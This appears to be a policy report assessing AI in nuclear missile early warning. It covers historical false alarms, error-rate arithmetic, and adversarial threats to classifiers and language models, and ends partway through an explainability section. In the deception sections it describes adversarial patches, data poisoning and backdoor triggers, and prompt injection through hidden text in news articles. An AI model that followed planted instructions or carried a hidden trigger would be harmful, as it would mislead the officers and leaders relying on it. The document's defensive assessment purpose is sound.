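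Classifiers that use different sensors can make the same mistake if they share training data. Suppose one classifier examines heat from satellites and another examines radar tracks, and developers trained both on the same library of simulated attacks. When the library was created, no space rockets flew from a certain stretch of ocean, so the library labels every launch from there as an attack, and both models learn to do the same. Years later, a company launches a commercial rocket from a ship in the area. The satellite detects real heat, the radar detects a real object, and both classifiers report an attack. The two sensors work on different physical principles, as dual phenomenology requires, but that gives no protection because the mistake is in the labels.

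A fusion model can create a common cause in another way. When the satellite registers a possible launch, the model may make the radar software search that patch of sky more closely and accept a fainter echo than usual. This helps detect real missiles, but it also makes a false radar track more likely after a false satellite alarm. If the radar software normally produces a false track once in 10,000 cases, but once in 100 when the satellite has prompted it, the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 1%, as in the example above. No public record shows either fault in a working warning centre, but both follow from how developers train and connect such models.

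A single cause can produce false warnings at more than one sensor in older systems too. Noise from the sun reportedly produced warnings at two Soviet radar stations, about 2,000 miles apart, on the same day in December 1982.

One protection is to give officers more than one path to the data. In 1980, as Hart and Goldwater describe, the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent their data directly to all four main American command posts, including NORAD. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their duty officers had two separate computations of any submarine missile attack. The other radars reported only to NORAD. In 1986, auditors at Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO) objected that the command posts did not process data identically, so their assessments of an attack could differ and cause momentary confusion. The complaint is fair, but if every command post runs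 the same software, they will all make the same errors, and officers will have no discrepancy to alert them.

An assessor should therefore ask who labelled the training data for each model, whether any model receives another's output, and whether officers can still see each sensor's data if they switch the fusion program off.

### What went wrong in past false alarms

A classifier can correct an error only if it works at the point where the error arises. In two of the five best-known false alarms, the sensor detected something harmless that resembled a missile. In two others, the sensor readings were correct but computers later in the warning system produced false data, and the fifth involved a real rocket.

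On 5 October 1960, the moon rose into the beams of the early warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which had been operating for only days. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the echoes set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, but the system predicted no impact points, so the staff treated the alarm as false. The moon also took twenty minutes to climb from the radar's lower beams to its upper ones, by which time real warheads would probably have landed. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also credits the missing impact points with showing that the alarm was false. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives a more dramatic version in which the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Neither official history mentions that figure.

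A trained classifier probably would not have prevented the moon alarm. The radar was new, so its developers would have had few or no moon echoes to train on. Engineers later solved the problem with a fixed filter that kept moon echoes out of the computer.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 is a better case for AI. Sunlight reflected from clouds apparently deceived a satellite, and the computer reported one American missile launch, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the early warning bunker that night, at a time of high tension over new American missiles in Europe. According to Physics Today, he judged the alarm false because he expected an American attack to involve a barrage of missiles rather than five, he doubted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.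 He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut" in an interview in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000).

Petrov's main argument is sound Bayesian reasoning. He compared how likely an American attack was to produce the warning he saw with how likely a faulty satellite system was to produce it. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence at first, because the radars would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later, but it grew stronger with every minute that they showed nothing. He also avoided treating the five detections as independent, a mistake that a program could easily make. They had one cause, so the last four added little evidence. With the error rates in the invented example, a program that made this mistake would have put the chance of an attack at about 50% after two detections and 99.99% after three.

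A classifier trained on enough examples of sunlit clouds at the right angles could plausibly have learned to reject them. Without those examples, it might have reported a launch with high confidence. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) argues that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed protocol and passed the warning on. But according to Peace Magazine, an alert had already gone to the general staff automatically, so Petrov's contribution was his assessment that it was false. Programmers could write his argument about the number of missiles into a rule, but that rule would have given the wrong answer in 1979, and it would be dangerous if an adversary opened with a few submarine missiles aimed at the leadership.

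On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for North America. They came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. In an explanation written for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had direct links to the sensors and noticed the discrepancy within sixty seconds. A conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

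Accounts of the 1979 alarm differ on important details. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and no nuclear forces raised their alert level. Brown had reason to reassure the President, but he was closer to the events. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion because the scenario came from software that was testing the computers. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

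A launch classifier that worked on the sensor data would not have helped in 1979, because that data was correct. A classifier that read the display instead might have made matters worse. The display showed a simulated Soviet missile attack, and developers would have trained the classifier on similar simulations, so it would probably have classified the scenario as a real attack with high confidence.

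The false alarms of June 1980 also came from a fault downstream of the sensors. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip in a communications computer had replaced some of the zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater list three signs that exposed the error: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The fault appeared again on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it.

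Good engineering was a better remedy than AI for NORAD's failures of 1979 and 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) attributes them to faulty procedures and insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD changed the format of the line test, added error checks and installed a display of the messages it was sending, which it had previously been unable to see. It also built a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulated attacks out of the live system. In 1985, however, GAO found that false events at NORAD had not stopped.

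If Robert Gates's memoir is right, one of these two alarms was within a minute of being reported to the President. He writes that National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski got a call in the night reporting 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles, and was about to phone Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive follows Gates in dating the call to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980, and the hour fits the June alarm well.

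In the fifth case, on 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews correctly detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. As the story is usually told, Norway had announced the launch but the notice never reached the crews, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before tracking showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. There is much less documentation than for the American cases, so it is hard to know how close Yeltsin came to a decision. A classifier that sorted objects into missiles and harmless phenomena would probably have labelled the rocket a missile, and it would have had no data about the missing notice.

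A less famous American alarm had a similar cause. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during troop training. American sensors detected them correctly, but one missile's possible paths covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). Everyone agreed that these were missiles, so better recognition would not have helped, though better tracking might have narrowed the range of paths sooner.

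### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

All of these events produced records of false alarms that a developer can use to train a model. But there has never been a nuclear missile attack, so the examples labelled "attack" have to be substitutes such as test flights and simulations.

Test flights can show whether a sensor detects missiles at all. Wainstein and colleagues report that an American radar network detected 198 of 210 Soviet intercontinental missile tests in 1966 and 1967, or 94%. This is one of the few public detection rates for a warning system. But tests usually involve one or a few missiles, launched from familiar sites on familiar paths. An attack might involve hundreds of missiles from operational silos and submarines, with overlapping heat plumes and radar echoes. It might also begin with strikes on the sensors themselves. A model could therefore score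 99% on test flights and do much worse in a real attack.

Developers can simulate a mass attack, but the simulation contains only what they thought to include. They can vary the number of missiles, the weather and the noise in each sensor. They are less likely to include a moonrise, a chip that writes twos at random, or a test scenario that leaks into the live display. They also have to guess the adversary's plan. If every simulated attack is large, the model may learn that small ones are harmless. When the developers test the model on more output from the same simulator, it will do well even if the simulator is wrong, because the training and test data have the same omissions.

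Distribution shift would change the classifier's error rates even if the initial estimates were right. A new missile may burn a different fuel or fly a lower path. The classifier might reject it as unfamiliar, which is a false negative, or match it to the most similar known type and predict the wrong target. The classifier might also report a launch when a satellite detects fires larger than any in the training data or sunlight on unusually high clouds.

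The Thule radar, which used fixed rules, had the same problem. After the engineers had dealt with the moon, electrical interference from vehicles and test equipment on the site set off false alarms. Then the growing number of satellites and fragments in orbit set off alarms at both Thule and its sister station in Alaska. Air Defense Command had a remedy for the satellites in place by July 1961. These three sources of error appeared in less than a year, and each had its own repair. Engineers can repair a trained classifier by retraining it with new examples added, but this may change its answers on events that it used to get right.

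Distribution shift also causes errors to cluster. The invented example averages ten false alarms a year, but a single week of strange weather might produce all ten, and a crew could mistake them for the start of an attack. An assessor should therefore ask for error rates by season, region and type of event as well as the yearly average, and should find out how the system handles an event unlike anything in its training data. The safest behaviour is to mark the event as unfamiliar and show officers the sensor data.

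### Setting the alarm threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and the command decides how high it must be to raise an alarm. Lowering the threshold detects more attacks but also causes more false alarms. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem" for the infrared satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming their operators with irrelevant detections. The table shows the trade-off for an invented classifier, again assuming 100,000 events a year and one attack in 1,000 years.

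| Threshold | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 100 a year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 100 | 10 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| High | 1 in 10 | 1 a year | 1 in 1,100 |
| Very high | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 200 |

None of these settings makes a single alarm trustworthy. Even when the classifier misses half of all attacks, 199 out of 200 alarms are false. Attacks are so rare that adjusting the threshold can't solve this problem. A command needs either independent confirmation or a much better classifier, which would reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

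The right threshold depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, M the harm from failing to act on a real attack, and F the harm from acting on a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If p is 1 in 10,000, M must be about 10,000 times F. Calling officers to a conference easily meets this condition, because a needless call does almost no harm. Launching missiles does not, because acting on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A state with submarines that would survive a first strike loses less by waiting, so it can require much stronger evidence before it launches.

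One alarm should therefore not trigger every response. The American system had a conference for each level of concern, and a classifier could feed the lowest level without influencing the higher ones. Even modest steps can be riskier than they look. Hart and Goldwater thought it prudent for SAC crews to start their engines in June 1980, because bombers have only minutes to escape. But journalists asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw an American alert and responded with their own. According to the National Security Archive, an official could not assure them that such a chain reaction wouldn't happen. American officers might then have taken the Soviet response as confirmation that the original alarm was real.

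### Whether AI would reduce false alarms

Supporters of AI in early warning have a reasonable case. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes three ways AI might help. It could filter out false missile tracks, compare a heat source with the signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to filter out false tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

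The past alarms support some of this. Filtering by speed might have dealt with the moon, and better image analysis might have dealt with the sunlit clouds. Checks for faulty equipment would address the largest group of American failures, although in 1979 and 1980 the faulty equipment was not a sensor, and a simple comparison with the raw data was enough to catch the error. In 1980 the satellites were already comparing heat sources with earlier Soviet launches, so a developer has to show that a trained model matches signatures better. Agahi also points out that judging whether a detected launch is a threat depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

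A lower false alarm rate can also be misleading. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, a double alarm was real about half the time. Suppose a new classifier cuts the first sensor's false alarms from ten a year to one and still detects 99% of attacks. If the sensors remain independent, a double alarm is now real about 91% of the time. But if the classifier shares training data with the second sensor's software, and 1% of the first sensor's remaining false alarms also set off the second, the figure falls to about 9%. The command would have removed most of the first sensor's false alarms but made the double alarm, its most important confirmation, much less reliable. There is some reason to expect such shared errors, because a good filter removes the easy cases and leaves those that look most like an attack.

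A developer who says that AI will reduce false alarms should be able to provide the following:

- Results for the old and new systems on the same events, with missed launches as well as false alarms. A filter that rejects everything has a perfect false alarm rate.
- Results on events recorded after the training ended, and on at least one type of missile that the developers deliberately kept out of the training data.
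- A count of separate causes as well as alarms, so that a hundred reflections from one bank of cloud do not pass for a hundred independent tests.
- A list of the events on which the new software and the other sensor's software were both wrong, with an explanation of each.
- Results with damaged, missing or simulated inputs, since bad data after the sensors caused the alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Even a complete set of test results would describe the system only under test conditions. It would not give an error rate for a real attack, because there are no real attacks to test the system on. Very low error rates are also hard to confirm because doing so takes so many trials. All the rates in these calculations apply only if nobody is trying to cause errors.

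## Checking resistance to deliberate deception

The error rates worked out so far are averages over events that nobody arranged, such as fires, space launches and sunlight on clouds. An adversary who finds an input that the software misreads can present it deliberately when it will do the most harm. The false positive rate for that event is the trick's success rate, rather than the average of 1 in 10,000.

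This matters most in a crisis. In the earlier example, on a day when leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, an alarm from two independent sensors had a 99.7% chance of being real. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone successfully fakes both signals that day, the chance that the double alarm is real falls to about 49%. Tension makes a real attack more likely, but it also gives people more reason to fake one, so leaders can't treat tension as evidence that the alarm is real without considering who else might want to trigger it.

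### Who would want a wrong warning

A state preparing a first strike would gain if its victim missed the attack, detected it a few minutes late, or had leaders who didn't believe a correct warning. A more common motive for deception is probably defensive. States hide mobile launchers to help them survive a first strike, so even a state with no plan to attack has a reason to deceive foreign image-analysis software in peacetime. Analysts who later discover the deception may still mistake it for preparation for an attack.

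A nuclear-armed rival has much less reason to fake its own attack, because the target could respond with real missiles. But a third party, whether a state or an armed group, might want two nuclear powers to fight each other, or want one of them to enter a war on its side. Cold War strategists called a war started by an outsider "catalytic". The outsider would have to make the false attack appear to come from the other power and hide its own role. Saltini warns that non-state actors as well as states could exploit the weaknesses of AI systems, but no attempt of this kind on a nuclear warning system is publicly known.

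An assessor needs a written threat model that lists the possible attackers and the aim, knowledge and access of each. An attacker's knowledge greatly affects the results. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the AI model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has to practise on a substitute and hope that the deception also works on the real model. Published success rates often assume a white-box attack, so they are most relevant if an adversary could steal the model or if the developer adapted it from one that anybody can download.

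The next table follows the data from the event to the leader who hears about it.

| Point on the path | Kind of deception | Access the attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical scene | Decoys, camouflage, printed patterns | Control of the objects or the ground that the sensor observes |
| Sensor | Jamming and spoofing | A transmitter or light source that reaches the sensor or its data link |
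| Training data | Poisoning | Any source from which developers collect data, or a place in the supply chain |
| Model in use | Altered files, planted instructions | The images or documents that the model reads |
| Information reaching leaders | Deepfakes, forged satellite images | None to the nuclear command system |

### Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns

Armies used decoys and camouflage long before AI, and an inflatable missile launcher can deceive both people and classifiers. Classifiers can also be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model misclassify them. The attacker typically uses a copy of the model to search for a pattern that lowers the model's score for the correct answer across many images. When the pattern is applied to a vehicle, a person sees a vehicle with an odd design on it, but the model may fail to detect the vehicle.

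Printed patterns have had mixed results in physical tests. The main tests on vehicles seen from above come from *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026).

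| Test | Set-up | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hartnett and colleagues | A Jeep in the Californian desert, filmed by drone, mostly from about 120 metres; four versions of one detector | The patterns were "entirely ineffective" |
| Woo and Lee | Three cars, filmed from about 40 and 60 metres; white-box attack | The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast model vehicles, photographed at distances scaled to match 12 to 49 metres | No success in the 21 pairs of photographs within the planned range |

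Woo and Lee got the strongest effect, but they measured the detector's confidence rather than how often it missed the car. They also didn't compare optimised patterns with random ones in their physical tests. In their digital tests, random patterns cut confidence by 16% to 29%, compared with 54% to 86% for optimised ones. Shrestha and colleagues made the same comparison in simulation and found that half to nine-tenths of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. A developer or critic who quotes a success rate without this control may be measuring very little of the optimised pattern's own effect.

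The failures don't settle the question either. If the patterns that Shrestha and colleagues printed worked 13.3% of the time, one in 20 such experiments would still produce 21 failures in a row, so the failures don't rule out the 12.1% rate that their simulation had predicted. Hartnett and colleagues caution that they did not explore the conditions systematically and judged some results by eye.

Distance probably protects satellites from printed patterns better than it protects drones. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, the pattern's success rate against one model fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres, because the camera no longer recorded the pattern's fine detail. They planned a two-metre pattern using a resolution of about 6 centimetres per pixel, which makes it about 36 pixels across. In a satellite image with 30 centimetres per pixel, it would be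 about seven pixels across. A small printed pattern is therefore unlikely to threaten satellite analysis, but this reasoning does not apply to nets or decoys that cover a whole site.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received from many positions into a picture of the ground. It works through cloud and at night, which makes it useful for tracking mobile launchers. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who adds reflecting objects to the scene around a military vehicle. An attacker who had full knowledge of the AI model but did not know the radar's viewing angle caused an error in 69.1% of cases. Randomly arranged reflectors did so in only 7.4%, so most of the effect came from exploiting the model rather than from the added clutter. When the attacker also knew the viewing angle, as earlier studies had assumed, the rate reached 99.2%.

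All of this was done in software. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on SAR, and their simulation leaves out radar shadows and background clutter. But they also give a reason to take attacks on SAR seriously. People find SAR images hard to read, so an analyst is more likely to depend on the software and less likely to notice something odd.

Infrared research mostly concerns hiding people and other warm objects from thermal cameras. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) describes patches that concealed people in both digital and physical tests, and criticizes earlier work for measuring success inconsistently. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), most existing physical methods rely on fixed patches, which blur and drift in temperature outdoors. It proposes a surface that changes how much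 heat it radiates in response to the scene. None of these experiments involved a missile launch. Early warning satellites detect the plume of a rocket motor from high orbit, so success rates for hiding people don't show whether the satellites would be easier or harder to fool.

### Jamming and spoofing the sensor

Jamming hides a real signal in noise, and spoofing feeds a sensor or data channel false signals that pass for real ones. Both need a transmitter, or a light source for an optical sensor, that can reach the equipment. Crews usually notice jamming because the picture degrades, which helps protect them from accepting a false track. But a command that suddenly loses a radar in a crisis may still wrongly suspect that an attack has begun.

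Spoofing is harder to do well. A false missile has to follow a path a real one could fly, and a second radar at another site has to register it in a matching position. No public test gives a success rate against early warning satellites or radars. The nearest recent research is again on SAR. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed a digital attack that resembles the effects of electronic jamming, but claim only a "strong potential" for carrying it out physically.

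An AI filter trained to remove noise might also remove the signs of jamming, leaving the crew with a clean but incomplete picture. Alternatively, it might learn to recognise jamming sooner than a person would. The assessor can ask the developer to jam the sensor in a test and record what appears on the display. The assessor should also insist that crews can always view the unfiltered signal.

### Poisoned training data

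Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the model later makes the mistakes an attacker wants. The crude version adds wrong labels and lowers overall accuracy, which ordinary tests can reveal. A backdoor is harder to find. The attacker plants examples that link a particular trigger, such as a mark on a vehicle or an unusual phrase, with a wrong answer. The model performs normally unless the trigger is present, so it can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

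Language models are more exposed because developers train them on text that anyone can publish. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number needed hardly grew with model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The experiment used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is unknown whether so few documents would be enough to subtly sabotage a much larger model.

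Launch classifiers learn mainly from simulations and recorded sensor data, which outsiders can't easily edit. But the records of foreign missiles come from foreign test flights, and a state that knows others are watching can run its tests differently from how it plans to fight. The resulting data will be genuine and correctly labelled, but misleading. An attacker could also get in through the contractors who write the simulators or the suppliers of ready-made models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo on nuclear command, warns that backdoors can come from tampered code as well as from poisoned data. It offers no measurements, and there are no public ones for a model in nuclear service.

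### Altered files and planted instructions

An attacker who can alter an image after the sensor has recorded it doesn't have to allow for weather, distance or printing. Published attacks are most successful under these conditions. For example, *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes small distortions of radar images that deceived target-recognition software more often than earlier methods did, in tests on a standard set of military vehicle images. The distortions were hard to see, but they were applied only to digital files.

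Hartnett and colleagues doubt that such attacks are realistic, since an intruder on a defender's network could probably do something more destructive than alter pixels. They make an exception for cases where one service collects the images, another analyses them, and the attacker alters the files in transit. Intelligence for nuclear decisions can work this way, especially when it includes commercial satellite images. The attacker may also care more about stealth than damage, since the defender would notice a crashed server but might not notice that a launcher was missing from one image.

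Prompt injection is the equivalent for language models. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so it may follow an instruction planted in a report. For example, if an LLM summarises foreign news for a watch officer, an attacker could publish an article with hidden text telling it to describe troop movements as routine. The Federation of American Scientists warns that attackers could use prompt injection to take over decision tools or make them leak secrets, but again without figures. Success rates from commercial chatbots would be a poor substitute, because they vary with the model, the safeguards and what the software has permission to do. An LLM that can send messages or change a database can do much more harm than one that only writes a summary for one reader.

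### Deepfakes, forged images and the president's information

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a Nuclear Threat Initiative study from November 2025, examines the last part of the path. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 senior experts on nuclear security and technology, starting from the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if AI undermines the information that person uses to decide. Several interviewees worried that an attacker could target what the president knows and believes, leading to "good decisions based on bad information".

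The interviewees said false information could be meant to prompt a mistaken retaliation, make the president doubt reports of a real attack, or make the president doubt that American or allied forces were ready, reliable and loyal. The methods they listed include poisoned data, cyberattacks on sensors, and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings) of people the president trusts. One interviewee expected deepfakes to arrive through unsecured media rather than official channels. Another pointed out that an LLM can produce a detailed, polished briefing immediately, and that the president might assume experienced staff had already weighed its contents.

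The interviews are useful evidence of what informed people fear, but not of how likely those fears are to come true. Shaw and colleagues present a range of views, not a consensus, and usually write "several" or "one interviewee" instead of giving numbers. The interviewees include the organisation's co-chair, Ernest Moniz, and Ray Rothrock, who helped fund the study. No experiment tested whether a deepfake would change a nuclear decision.

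Deepfakes could do more harm in the days before an alarm than in the few minutes between briefing and order, when a fake recording would have to compete with the STRATCOM commander on a secure line. With days to work, forgeries could change what leaders believe about the adversary. In the earlier example, a single alarm was about 350 times as likely to be real on the crisis day as on an ordinary one. Forged reports that convinced leaders they were in such a crisis could therefore make them more likely to believe a false alarm, without anyone tampering with a sensor.

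Forged satellite images could work in the same way, by appearing to confirm preparations that don't exist. Public analysts have become good at using satellite images to confirm this sort of activity. Shaw and colleagues describe how Jeffrey Lewis's team located a North Korean factory for missile launch vehicles by building a computer model from a propaganda video and matching its windows to satellite pictures. Because the method depended on a video released by the North Korean government, a government could try to exploit it with a fake. The forger would have to make the fake agree with older pictures, images from other companies' satellites and the accounts of people who know the place. States with their own satellites can photograph the site again, but this may take hours, which is fast enough to check a claim about a factory but perhaps too slow for a claim that launchers left their garrison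 that morning.

### How far the usual reassurances hold

Nuclear networks are hard to reach from outside, which protects the files and the model well against attack but gives little protection against manipulation of the scene that sensors observe, the training data or the leader's other sources of information. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed said, "You don't have to touch a system to attack it." Isolation also tends to weaken over time, because engineers must bring in updates, new training data and spare parts. An assessor should check each of these routes rather than accept a diagram showing no internet connection as proof of isolation.

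Physical attacks are fragile, which is reassuring for launch detection because hiding a large missile attack would mean hiding many plumes at once from a sensor that the attacker can't test against. Hiding launchers is easier because an adversary can rehearse on its own territory for years, and a few percentage points of success across a large force may be worth having.

Older systems can be deceived too, and in 1979 a test scenario deceived a missile warning system without any attacker. In a fair comparison, testers would therefore try the same deception on the old equipment, the new software and a human analyst. The simulated SAR results suggest how AI might do worse, since carefully chosen reflectors deceived the model about nine times as often as random ones. Someone with a copy of a model can also try a deception on it thousands of times in private, which would be much harder to do with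 a radar crew.

Provoking a nuclear false alarm would endanger the attacker too. That danger should deter a cautious government, so a nuclear rival seems more likely to try to cause missed detections or make operators doubt real warnings than to fake an attack. The danger is less likely to deter an outsider who expects to stay hidden, or a government that wants only to confuse its opponent and misjudges the response. Rivals could also cause small false alarms to see how the other side reacts, or to make its crews distrust the new software. Each false alarm would pose little immediate danger, so fear of retaliation might not prevent them.

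### What the defences cost

Adversarial training adds deceptive examples, with the right labels, to the training data. It helps against the kinds of deception that the developers included, but it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In a 2018 experiment, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it on a model that classified small photographs. Accuracy under a strong digital attack rose from 3.5% to 46%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95% to 87%. Methods have improved since, but even a small loss of accuracy matters in a warning classifier. In the example with 100,000 events a year, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.01% to 0.02% would double the false alarms from ten to twenty.

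Input checks look for signs of tampering before the model gives its answer. They take some computing time, but wrongly rejecting genuine events is a bigger problem. In the same example, a check that flags 1% of genuine events would hold back 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day, for somebody to examine. Since no sensor has recorded a nuclear attack, a real one might also look strange enough to be flagged, so a flagged event must never be treated as false for that reason alone. Attackers also adapt. Shrestha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that smoother patterns designed for printing may be harder for some of these checks to detect.

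Data provenance is a record of where each item came from and who has changed it. Shaw and colleagues propose cryptographic records that would let a command verify exactly which data trained a model. This would make later tampering much easier to detect, but it wouldn't establish that the data was true, since even a staged missile test can have a perfect record. Strict provenance also slows updates and rules out much public and commercial data, which may leave the model less accurate on unfamiliar events. The equivalent for leaders is to act only on messages from authenticated channels and to call back a person who appears in an unexpected recording, though the call uses up minutes in a crisis.

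Shaw and colleagues also describe a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models vote on a warning. If a deception has an independent one-in-ten chance of working on each of three models, it will work on at least two of them only 2.8% of the time. But deceptions often carry over from one model to another. Lemeire and colleagues designed reflector arrangements against one SAR model and tried them on another with a different design. The second model made errors in 76.9% of cases, more than the targeted model did. Other pairs of models shared far fewer errors, so a developer who relies on voting should measure how many deceptions work on both models in each pair.

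Sensors of different kinds offer better protection because a trick that deceives one may not work on the other. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that patterns which deceive an ordinary camera can't just be copied onto hot or cold materials to deceive an infrared one, since the two record different kinds of radiation. Lemeire and colleagues make the same point about optical attacks and radar. Suppose that on the crisis day discussed earlier, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone attempts a fake. If one trick always deceives both sensors, a double alarm has about a 49% chance of being real. If the attacker needs a separate trick for each sensor and each works one time in ten, that chance rises to about 99%.

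As with accidental errors, a fusion program that links the two sensors can cancel this benefit. Checking both sensors also takes time, because officers have to wait for the radar.

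## Checking whether an output can be understood and challenged

A commander can ask a human analyst how they reached a conclusion, then dispute the logic or the data. Tegmark pointed out that a misunderstanding may be harder to clear up in time if a computer did all the analysis. Any warning system will sometimes be wrong, by accident or through deliberate deception, so the people who receive its output need some way to dispute it.

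A model is opaque when its users or designers cannot tell why it gave a particular output. In nuclear warning, opacity covers three separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

### Designers, operators and adversaries

The designers may be unable to trace the model's reasoning. A deep learning model computes its answer from millions or billions of parameters, and engineers can inspect every one of them without learning why the model classified a heat source as a missile. In other cases, the party in control could explain the output but chooses not to tell users, which *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls "shallow opacity". A contractor who keeps the alarm rules secret creates this kind of opacity, and the command can remove it by requiring disclosure in the contract.

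Operators may be unable to question an output in the minutes they have. SIPRI notes that even people who fully understand a system's logic may lack the time to assess its output, or may find the data too complex. Training matters too, because a rule that is obvious to its programmer may mean nothing to a duty officer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) explains that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system.

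An adversary state may be unable to tell what the system does. If American bomber crews start their engines, Russian officers can't see whether a person, a fixed rule or a trained model prompted the move. SIPRI expects military AI in general to make capabilities and intentions more ambiguous. Better explanations for American officers would not help the Russians, and publishing the model would give attackers what they need for a white-box attack. States can instead exchange general information about their systems, such as whether software is allowed to cancel an alarm.

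### What an officer needs to see

Suppose that two minutes after a launch, a duty officer's screen reads "submarine-launched missile, 99%". The object is actually a commercial rocket fired from a ship, like the one that two classifiers misidentified in the earlier example. With only that line, the officer can believe the software or ignore it, but has no evidence for challenging its result. The table shows what a better display would add.

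| What the officer needs | What the display shows | What the officer can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw sensor data | The satellite's heat images and the brightness of the plume, second by second | There is a real rocket motor, and only one |
| Confidence figure | 99%, with a note that 11 of the last 120 alerts with this score were missiles | The 99% is worth much less than it appears |
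| Alternatives considered | Land-based missile 0.6%, gas flare 0.3%, sunlit cloud 0.1% | "Space rocket" is missing, so the software could not have chosen it |
| What would change the verdict | A motor still burning at minute four would rule out every submarine missile on file | The answer may come just as the first report is due |

With this information, the officer could report a single object that may be a space rocket and have someone check for launch notices. The software can't check the notices itself if nobody connected it to them.

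Raw data is fairly easy to supply, but it must reach the screen without passing through the classifier. Otherwise, a fault in the classifier could corrupt both the data and the output. It is much harder for the developer to work out how the model would have responded to a different event. Feature-attribution methods are meant to do something close to this.

### Explaining a classifier

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. For an image, the result is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the most influential areas. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, calculates these scores using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit fairly among partners.

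A small example shows how SHAP works. Suppose a classifier's missile score depends on a heat source's brightness and speed. With typical harmless values for both, the score is 10%. Substituting the source's real brightness raises it to 30%, substituting only its real speed raises it to 20%, and substituting both raises it to 90%. Brightness therefore adds 20 points if it is substituted first and 70 if it is substituted after speed, and SHAP assigns it the average, 45. Speed gets 35 in the same way. The two contributions add up to 80 points, the difference between 10% and 90%.

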